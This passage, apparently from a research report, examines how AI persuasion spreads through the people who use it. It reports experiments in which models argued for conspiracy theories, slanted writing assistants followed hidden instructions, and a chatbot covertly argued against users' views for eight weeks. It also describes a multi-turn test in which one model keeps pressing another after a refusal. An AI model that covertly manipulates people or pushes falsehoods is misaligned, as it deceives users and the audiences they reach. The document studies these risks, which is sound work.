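People counted as ready to post in favor of a theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing the post above 50 out of 100. After chats in which the AI argued against a theory, the share of people ready to post in favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share ready to post against it rose by 22.2. After chats in which the AI was supposed to argue for the theory, Claude produced the largest rise in the share ready to post in favor, 8.8 points, but even this was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).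 Yet Claude had changed beliefs more when it argued for the theories than when it argued against them.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these chats and refused in another 15.6%, so both belief in the theory and willingness to post in favor of it fell. If all four models count equally, the fall with GPT-5.2 nearly cancels the rises with the other three, leaving an average increase of about 0.1 points.

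Costello and colleagues give two figures for how much more sharing changed when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. The difference was 28-fold across all chats, but roughly threefold among chats in which the model did as instructed. The threefold figure is a better guide to how people respond to persuasion, because the 28-fold figure also reflects GPT-5.2's refusals.

Changes in belief were only moderately correlated with changes in sharing (0.41 when the AI argued for a theory and 0.34 when it argued against). Among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side, arguing against a theory affected sharing more than arguing for it did. An AI may therefore change what an audience hears without changing the intermediary's belief, in which case pass-through has no meaningful value. The relayed effect can also be that friends no longer see a post they would otherwise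 have read, such as one about chemicals in the sky.

### Why people might hold back

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* (Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. The 3,038 people who were shown news headlines expected to gain more in reputation from sharing those they thought were true, even when the headlines favored their own party. On Twitter, true headlines that favored a user's party also received more approval than false ones.

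But the people in those surveys were judging the headlines for themselves. Someone whom an AI has talked into a conspiracy theory thinks it is more likely to be true, and so might expect credit for sharing it. The reputational explanation works only if that person suspects others still think the theory is false. That is plausible for conspiracy theories, which most people know are disreputable, but less so for an obscure claim about crop yields, on which the audience has no view.

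The asymmetry may also have a simpler explanation. Discussing a theory at length and then writing a second post about it might make people more cautious, whichever side the AI takes. If this alone made them 7.5 points less willing to post in favor of the theory, then without it the 23.9-point fall would have been 16.4 points, and Claude's 8.8-point rise would have been 16.3. The asymmetry would almost disappear. General caution would also explain why the asymmetry appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's position.

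Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier studies had found that chatting with an AI about an unrelated topic barely changes belief in conspiracy theories. Those results don't show that sharing would also stay the same. A group that wrote both posts but discussed an unrelated topic in between would show how much of the difference comes from persuasion.

No one read the posts, either. Participants imagined addressing the public on social media, and they may have been bolder or more guarded than they would be with a friend. According to research that Costello and colleagues cite, what people say they will share predicts what they actually share reasonably well, but estimating pass-through would also require measuring how the posts affect readers.

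### From an article to a few sentences

Even willing people pass on very little of what they have read. The political scientist Taylor Carlson studied this with a version of the children's game of telephone, described in *Through the Grapevine* (2019). First, 150 people read a *New York Times* article about the candidates for the 2016 US presidential election and wrote a message telling others about it. Another 150 people read those messages and wrote their own, and a third group did the same with the second group's messages.

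The 1,659-word article contained 228 pieces of information. The first group's messages averaged 53 words and conveyed about 3% of them, or roughly seven. Later retellings lost much less, and the third group's messages still averaged 43 words. Almost all the loss therefore happened when the first group condensed the article, as an AI system's user does with a conversation when telling a friend about it.

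The information people passed on was vague but seldom wrong. For example, "There are 17 Republicans running" might become "there are many Republicans running." The article was essentially a list, which may be harder to retell than an argument, and Carlson did not reward participants for being thorough. A friend who asks questions could also learn more than a single message contains.

Still, a loss on this scale would change how the audience is persuaded. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o made about 35 claims per conversation. If a user passed on 3% of them to a friend, the friend would hear roughly one. Factual argument seems to account for much of an AI's success in changing minds about conspiracy theories, so a friend who hears only the conclusion and a single fact has to rely far more on trust in the user. Users can avoid the loss by forwarding the AI's text instead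 of retelling the argument.

People also add their own slant. In a second experiment, Carlson had 492 people read a neutral Reuters article about US economic growth in early 2017, shortly after Donald Trump took office. They then wrote what they would tell someone else about it, in an average of 37 words. Republicans passed on more of the good economic news, and Democrats passed on more of the bad. Yet 74% of the writers said they were trying to inform the other person objectively, and fewer than 2% said they were trying to mislead. If an AI gave two users the same balanced summary, their friends could therefore hear two different stories, even if no one planned it.

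### Learning and persuasion at second hand

Carlson then showed about 1,000 other Americans either the Reuters article or one of the messages, and tested them on six true-or-false statements before and after. People who read the article got about 0.4 more answers right the second time, while people who read a message improved by less.

People learned about as much as the article's readers only when their message came from someone who belonged to the same party and knew more than they did. The writer's knowledge seemed to matter more than the shared party, which is encouraging for anyone who learns about AI-assisted research from a competent colleague.

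This result needs some caution because Carlson defined "knew more" relative to the reader. Readers who started with few correct answers were therefore more likely to receive a message from someone who "knew more", and they also had the most room to improve. Carlson notes that the pattern does not hold under definitions that ignore what readers initially knew.

Opinions can spread further than facts. In *No Need to Watch* (2018), Druckman, Levendusky and McLain studied people who had not seen partisan media but discussed politics with people who had. According to Carlson's summary, these people shifted dramatically toward the media's side, and discussion amplified the media's effect. That suggests pass-through can be greater than 1. But a person may hear the same slant from several viewers, who may also add arguments of their own, so the figure would not describe what a single intermediary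 can do.

Persuasion may change one opinion in the intermediary and a different one in the audience. In Carlson's experiment, the Reuters article made readers less confident about the economy, while the messages about it had no clear effect on confidence. Messages written by Republicans and independents did raise approval of Trump's overall performance, which the article had not. Among Democrats who read a Republican's message, the share who strongly disapproved of him fell from about 74% to 68%.

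The writers had brought the president into a story about growth figures. One told the reader that they hated Trump but that he seemed to be getting the numbers up, a small example of arguing against one's apparent interest. A researcher who measured only readers' economic confidence would have found almost no relayed effect and missed the change in how readers saw the president.

### What survives retelling

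Some kinds of content survive retelling better than others. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) had 1,080 people in Britain retell short stories in chains of three. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disease spread either through contaminated feces in the toilets or by touch.

People passed on more of a story when it included a detail that was negative or described a threat. A disgusting detail made no clear difference, although earlier experiments had found that disgust makes stories more likely to be passed on.

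People can share a story online without having to remember it, so Acerbi asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories on social media. Negative details made people more willing to share, but threats no longer did. Threats may have made the stories easier to remember without making them seem worth sharing.

The impression a message leaves can also outlast its content. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tracked information about the risks of a controversial antibacterial agent as it passed from person to person. The details gradually disappeared, but the sense of danger spread and grew. If this holds for arguments that begin with an AI, a campaign against the tram line could have an advantage over the campaign for it, because "It's dangerous for cyclists" is short, negative and easy to remember, even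 after the speaker has forgotten the accident figures behind it.

AI systems lose different things than people do when they retell a story. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 AI agents, each of which relayed the important parts to the next. On average, 34% of the tracked details survived to the end, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The agents still kept far more than Carlson's participants did after one step, although the agents' story was much shorter.

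The agents tended to keep names and places and to drop quotes, expressions of doubt and attributions. Human readers found the resulting text more credible than the original but remembered fewer facts from it. A user who asks an AI for a summary may therefore start with a version that sounds more certain than its sources, before adding any distortion of their own.

### What people can say without embarrassment

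These findings suggest that people pass on what they can remember and say without embarrassment. They should then rarely repeat claims that would make them look gullible, and more often repeat short claims that sound respectable, even if an AI is equally good at persuading them of both. No one has yet tested this by having an AI argue for claims that differ in how awkward they are to repeat and then measuring the opinions of people who hear them secondhand.

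People should be more likely to pass on a claim if it is true, but they can only judge whether it seems safe to repeat. Accurate facts can still mislead when someone leaves out the context, a tactic known as paltering. Costello and colleagues found that when the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, even the most accurate quarter of chats raised belief by 11.5 points. A person could repeat a true but misleading fact from such a chat without fear of correction and leave a friend to draw the false conclusion. The experiment on sharing did not test this separately, so its encouraging result may apply mainly to claims that are easy to recognize as dubious.

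What people share also depends on who will see it. Acerbi's participants were willing to share the stories with friends only two-thirds as often as anonymously. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* reports experiments suggesting that people share more partisan news, sometimes including false news, when they want to connect with an audience that agrees with them. In a group that already believes in chemtrails, posting a debunking would be more embarrassing than posting the conspiracy theory, so the advantage that Costello and colleagues found for debunking could shrink or even reverse.

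Embarrassment could also keep corrections from spreading. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction reached only the person who had talked to the AI. Friends who had heard the theory in the meantime would still believe it unless that person went back and admitted to having been fooled.

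## AI-drafted text sent under a person's own name

An AI system can reach an audience through someone it hasn't persuaded of anything. Suppose a farmer in the cooperative mildly prefers to keep the advisory service and asks a chatbot to turn two reasons into a letter to the board. The chatbot writes that closing the service would be a serious mistake. The farmer sees nothing to disagree with and sends the letter, and the board concludes that the farmer feels strongly about the service.

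The farmer's opinion hasn't changed, but the letter still has a relayed effect if it persuades the directors more than the farmer's own words would have.

### What writers approve

Röttger and colleagues studied this route in five linked experiments. In the main one, 1,501 people in Britain edited AI-written paragraphs to match their opinions. Each person first rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100, and for each proposal listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote the AI version from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph.

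The writers seldom edited the AI version, and when they did, their changes were usually small. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion in 63% of cases, and preferred their own in 16%. They had already written a paragraph, so choosing the AI version didn't save them work. In about half the cases where they chose it, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

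### What readers infer

AI help made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme to the 10,017 readers, on a 100-point scale. They also seemed richer, much better educated, more hopeful and less angry. Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how acceptable they would find some of these changes.

| How the writing or writer seemed with AI help | Change in readers' ratings (points out of 100) | How acceptable writers found such a change (0 to 100) |
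|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 81 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 73 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 72 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35 |

AI help also made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged against what the writers had said about themselves. This may be partly because the help changed hesitant writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. A board that received forty such letters would find it harder to tell which farmers were sure of their opinion.

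When people write their own draft first, the problem is reduced but not removed. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's level of agreement with the proposal to work from, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph.

An AI model can change what a text means even when asked only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready." A model told to fix only the grammar reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" and still concluded that America was not ready.

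AI help doesn't always make people sound more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than people who wrote without it. These heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question. The result is compatible with the British study, where the models always had some indication of the writer's opinion and so had a side to argue. Someone who just asks for an essay on money and happiness may get one that takes no side.

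### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the paragraph's author. The readers believed the author would receive triple the amount sent and could return some of it, so sending more money was a sign of trust. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more than unassisted ones.

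In the last experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than human-written ones did. This comes unusually close to measuring a relayed effect directly, because the same people produced both kinds of paragraph on the same proposals. The effect is small, but it adds to whatever the writers could have achieved in their own words.

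Both experiments used 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI help had changed readers' impressions the most, and 200 in which it had changed them the least. In the first set, AI-assisted writers received 2.49 pence more, the measure of trust, and moved readers 2.87 points further. In the second, they received only 0.58 pence more and were not significantly more persuasive.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that these effects come from the distortion and not from AI help as such. Better writing could also explain them. AI help changed impressions most when a person's own paragraph was weak, so many of the high-distortion pairs probably compared a polished paragraph with a poor one. A good human editor might have produced much of the same gain. Under either explanation, people who already write well should expect less from AI help than people who don't.

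### Why human review is a weak safeguard

Organizations often rely on a person to approve AI-written text before it goes out. The low rate of editing casts doubt on this safeguard, though the writers might not have known what to look for. Röttger and colleagues therefore repeated the task with 669 new writers and warned most of them before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Some warnings mentioned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None reliably changed how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it.

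The researchers take this as evidence that ignorance is not the main cause. But knowing about a general tendency may not help someone spot it in a particular paragraph. The farmer who reads that closing the service would be "a serious mistake" will probably ask whether that is right, not whether "a mistake" would be closer to his view. A warning that showed writers how readers would judge the specific paragraph might work better.

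Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. In another experiment with 769 writers, AI help made them seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the model had a 113-word instruction to avoid this, the increase was 6.2 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

Reranking was more successful. For each request, the model wrote ten candidate paragraphs. A second model, trained on the ratings from the main experiment, predicted how extreme each candidate would make the writer seem. A third used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The program then chose the candidate closest to that level, penalizing overshoots more heavily than undershoots. This cut the increase in apparent extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

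The writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, preferring the AI version to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without reranking. Readers who think a writer is extreme also tend to think the writer is confident and clear, so choosing less extreme paragraphs removed some of the confidence and clarity that the writers wanted. A company that used this fix might lose users to competitors that didn't.

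Some scientists evidently submitted AI-generated reviews of papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, despite the risk to their reputations, which might have been expected to make them check AI text more carefully. Senior researchers can see reviewers' names, and the rules forbid reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detector classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at papers that had received one human-written review and one AI-generated one. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. The AI may not account for the whole gap, because reviewers who break the rule may be more lenient or less careful anyway.

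### Assistants with a built-in slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to favor one side, unlike in the studies above. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused and that had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

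The assistant roughly doubled the chance that a sentence argued for the side it favored, even though people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only about one in nine entirely from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, so speed explains part of it, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

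The assistant also changed what the writers thought. Afterward, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The opinions in the posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' own opinions by about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different scales, but it suggests that readers of the posts would see a larger change than had occurred in the writers' own views.

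Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The experiment used an early model and a topic, social media, on which few people have fixed opinions. Later work suggests that the finding is not limited to that topic. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) cites experiments in which slanted assistants changed people's minds on a range of social issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites evidence that paragraph-length suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones. This matters because people now often ask for a complete draft.

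Bhat and colleagues also studied how the influence works by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analyzing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers then considered whether they agreed with a suggestion, and built on it if they did. Topics in the assistant's suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished post, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The assistant may therefore influence what someone argues even if they delete every sentence it wrote.

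The writers felt fully in control because they could have changed anything in the draft. But the ability to make changes is a poor test of the AI's influence, since writers who change nothing have it too.

Jakesch and colleagues created the slant with a few lines of hidden text. A company or government that controls a popular assistant could do the same, and the assistant's users would unknowingly spread the message under their own names. A slant can also arise by accident from the way a company trains its model.

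### When readers learn that AI helped

Labeling a message as coming from an AI does little to make it less persuasive, at least on policies about which few people have firm views. But readers seem to think less of a person who used AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the supposed writers of letters, essays, stories and other texts, then rate them again after being told what share of each text AI had written or edited. AI had in fact written all the texts, so the readers were responding to what they had been told rather than to differences in the writing.

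Readers' ratings of an author's trustworthiness, warmth, competence and likability fell further when AI had contributed a larger share of the text. The drops in trustworthiness and warmth were largest for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in the hospital. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. Asking the same people to rate an author twice may have exaggerated the drop, since it suggests to them that the new information should matter.

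*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people were trusted less if they disclosed using AI, even when others already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much after learning that AI had been used, but thought its author less qualified. This penalty may not apply everywhere, since *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no such change for ordinary text messages.

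These experiments mostly measured what readers thought of the author. Readers may think less of a writer and still accept the argument, so the results don't show whether disclosure would cancel the 1.41 points of extra persuasion in the British study.

### Why senders keep quiet

A sender who says nothing usually pays no penalty. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. If readers take the possibility of AI into account, their impression of a sender should be an average:

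impression when unsure = (chance a person wrote it × impression if a person did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI did)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers would rate the sender 80 if they knew the sender wrote the email and 50 if they knew AI did. If they think there is a one in three chance that AI wrote it, they should rate the sender 70. In the experiment, readers who weren't reminded about AI judged senders almost exactly as if they knew a person had written the email. Even readers who were told that AI might have written it judged senders too favorably. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

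In the invented example, the sender loses 30 points by disclosing that AI drafted the text and none by staying silent. Disclosure mainly benefits readers, who can then judge how much they can learn about the sender from the wording.

Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people in the United States a description of someone using AI to write and asked them to take the part of either the reader or the writer. The odds of thinking disclosure necessary were about 80% lower among those taking the writer's part. If three-quarters of readers thought it necessary, for example, about 38% of writers would.

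This figure applies when the writer let the AI lead with little guidance. In the same estimates, the gap almost disappears when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI closely. Readers wanted disclosure most when the AI had led, while writers, if anything, thought it less necessary then. Fang and colleagues suggest that people give themselves too much credit for the result. If so, writers will be least likely to volunteer that they used AI when readers most want to know.

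Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It flagged 4.5% of opinion articles as at least partly AI-written, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. The flagged opinion articles included some by senators, chief executives and Nobel Prize winners. In a separate check of 200 flagged news articles from a wide range of American papers, only 7 disclosed AI use.

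The detector rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, but it can't show what the AI contributed. A senator may have dictated every argument and used AI only to shorten the article, or may have asked AI for an article on tariffs and signed the result. A reader who trusts the senator's judgment would want to know which happened.

### Readers who know the sender

The main limitation of the British study is that its readers judged strangers from a single paragraph. The cooperative's directors already know that their analyst is competent, so AI help should do less for the analyst's reputation than it did for the strangers'. But the directors also know how cautious the analyst normally is. If the evidence is described as "clear" in an AI-drafted memo where the analyst would have written "suggestive," the directors may take the word more seriously than a stranger would.

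Readers who know the sender may also notice that a memo doesn't sound like that person, and they can ask the sender questions. A farmer who comes to the board meeting may turn out to care much less about the advisory service than the letter implied. Zhu and Molnar did include emails from people close to the recipient, but their participants only imagined the relationship.

Many of the most influential people already write clearly and confidently, so AI help may affect which points they make more than how they come across. If a respected columnist accepts one argument suggested by a slanted assistant, thousands of readers will see that argument under a name they trust.

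## What current persuasion tests measure and leave out

In most persuasion tests, researchers record what a person thinks before and after talking to an AI system. They don't measure the effect on other people if that person then writes a column, briefs a board or argues with a neighbor.

### The standard experiment

The experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI systems against champion debaters follow the usual design on a large scale, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In most of them, the researchers took these steps:

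1. Recruit adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
2. Have each person rate their agreement with a policy, using three questions on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Randomly assign the person to a persuader, or to a control group that chats with an AI about something neutral.
4. Let the two exchange messages for two to ten turns.
5. Ask the three questions again.
6. Compare the answers of the two groups.

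The control group matters because people's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice. If support for a policy rose from 40 to 55 among people who talked to a persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect would be 13 points, not 15.

An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), used the same approach to compare AI systems with each other. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), a conversation moved opinions by around 10 points, 41 to 52% more than a single written message. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to use more information, and both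 made it less accurate.

The 2026 experiments added human opponents. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the results reflect what each persuader wrote rather than the effect of a human or AI label.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
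| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations.

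### The coached debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from sending AI-written text. A fair contest between people and AI needs that rule, but it excludes a case that is common outside the lab, in which a person uses an AI's arguments to persuade someone else.

The coached debaters came closest to that combination. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Then they argued the same issues again with people recruited through Prolific. Some of these people also talked to an AI in other sessions, but each session within the study covered a different issue, so any gain the debaters got from the AI would be close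 to a relayed effect.

The gain was 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so there may have been no gain. The debaters adopted the AI's approach of making many factual claims, but only slightly. Their checkable claims per conversation rose by 1.6, from about three to between four and five, while the AI made about 37.

This study is a rare case in which researchers exposed people to a persuasive AI and then measured how much those people changed others' opinions. The effect was small, but the study was not designed to test relaying. The debaters also got more practice and feedback, which may account for any improvement, and they were already so good at arguing that they had less to learn than most people. They also had to type everything themselves, whereas a farmer who forwards a chatbot's letter to the board passes on every claim in it.

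### Other kinds of test

Refusal tests measure whether a model will produce persuasive material. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, runs an automated version that lasts several turns. One model plays a user who wants, for instance, an essay arguing that vaccines are unsafe, and it keeps pressing after the other model refuses. The company uses subjects on which the science is settled because the right response is obvious. If pressure works on these subjects, it will probably also work on disputed ones.

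*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test that counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. One reason for this is that an argument that fails with the person in the conversation can still influence vulnerable people whom the testers never considered. Another is that success is difficult to measure. Human experiments are expensive and, on subjects such as terrorism, hard to justify, and simulated people don't reliably show what real people would believe.

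Neither kind of test would have caught the agent in the analyst trial, because the agent argued honestly for defensible methods, which no model should refuse to do.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx built DeliberationBench to judge whether an AI's influence is good for people. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, then compared the resulting opinion changes with those from four Deliberative Polls, events at which ordinary people study an issue and discuss it with each other. The standard for good influence therefore includes what people learn from one another, but the AI conversations were all one-on-one.

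AI companies have also run their own tests. Linch describes one in which OpenAI had its models write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors rated the quality of the arguments, and GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Because this test measures how good an argument looks to a paid rater, it is a less direct measure of the argument's effect on its audience than the standard experiment. In Anthropic's 2024 test, its Claude 3 model was about as persuasive as people.

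### Who the rules have in mind

Official definitions of manipulation are somewhat broader than the tests. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. This includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot misleading a minister would count. The code does not specifically mention colleagues who then believe the minister, though a company could reasonably include them when it estimates the harm.

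Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It defined the danger as large changes in beliefs and behavior over the course of interactions with the model, which describes the model's direct effect on the people who use it. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its usage policies and other rules.

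The EU also requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, under Article 50 of its AI Act. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,500 people in Britain, run in the week before the rule took effect. Some participants saw a label modeled on the EU's design, while others were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

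Both notices are shown to the user. An analyst who sees "this chatbot is trying to persuade you" may argue back harder, but the directors who read the analyst's report would learn of the warning only if the analyst mentioned it. Few of the analysts in the trial mentioned the agent.

### What the standard design leaves out

Suppose the cooperative's analyst, one of its directors and a farmer take part in a standard experiment, and each moves 10 points toward closing the advisory service. The average effect is 10 points, and all three count equally toward it. But the director has a vote, the analyst is about to brief everyone who has one, and the farmer may never mention the subject again.

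The design also gives the AI no choice of whom to approach, because the researchers match it with participants at random. A system might be very good at persuasion but very bad at working out whom the directors listen to, or the reverse. Its average effect may also poorly predict its effect on the people others consult, who tend to know more. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

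The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

Attitude questions can also miss influence that works through a draft or a decision. In the analyst trial, asking about closing the service before and after would have missed the agent's influence on the choice of methods. People may also change their attitudes without changing their behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on political actions were uncorrelated, and in which the fact-heavy style that changes attitudes best was less effective at getting people to act.

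Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue more broadly that researchers have reduced persuasion to a short-term change in an individual's attitude in response to a stimulus. Communication scholars have long treated it as a process that unfolds over time and includes what people do and what information they look for afterward. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomized experiments are good at establishing causes, but want researchers to also study how people make sense of the AI.

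An average change in opinion can hide differences in how people see a chatbot. Researchers who read participants' conversations with a chatbot about conspiracy theories found that some resisted because they thought it was naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Other people imagine that a chatbot consults everything humanity knows. A user from each group might report the same change of opinion, but one might tell friends about a curious thing a gullible machine had said, while the other might repeat what it said as settled fact.

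Wardle and colleagues identify four gaps, all about the user: what users think the AI is, what human traits they see in it, how they think it works, and how well they can judge its claims. A researcher could fill all four without learning anything about the user's friends.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Tests of a single conversation also can't measure what happens when people use the same AI for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

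For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. During the final survey, each person in one of those groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a standard experiment.

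Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, a change that chance could easily explain.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's app, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income.

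Rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, their views moved by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more covert conversations were not persuaded more.

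The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. In a side experiment on the same app, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of a covert argument was 0.14, twice the estimate for all participants. These people weren't a random group, so the number is only suggestive.

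Users were slightly more likely to say the covert chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend. A company that made its chatbot argue harder and more often would risk losing users. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could also train a model to be persuasive instead of relying on instructions, or feed it slanted sources, and that either might have a larger effect than they found.

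### Whether lab results carry over

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. An AI conversation costs a few cents, but Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once it has paid to find people willing to have one, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the cost of the conversation alone would suggest.

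*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in touch for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 voters on its list. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, did badly and fell short of their polls.

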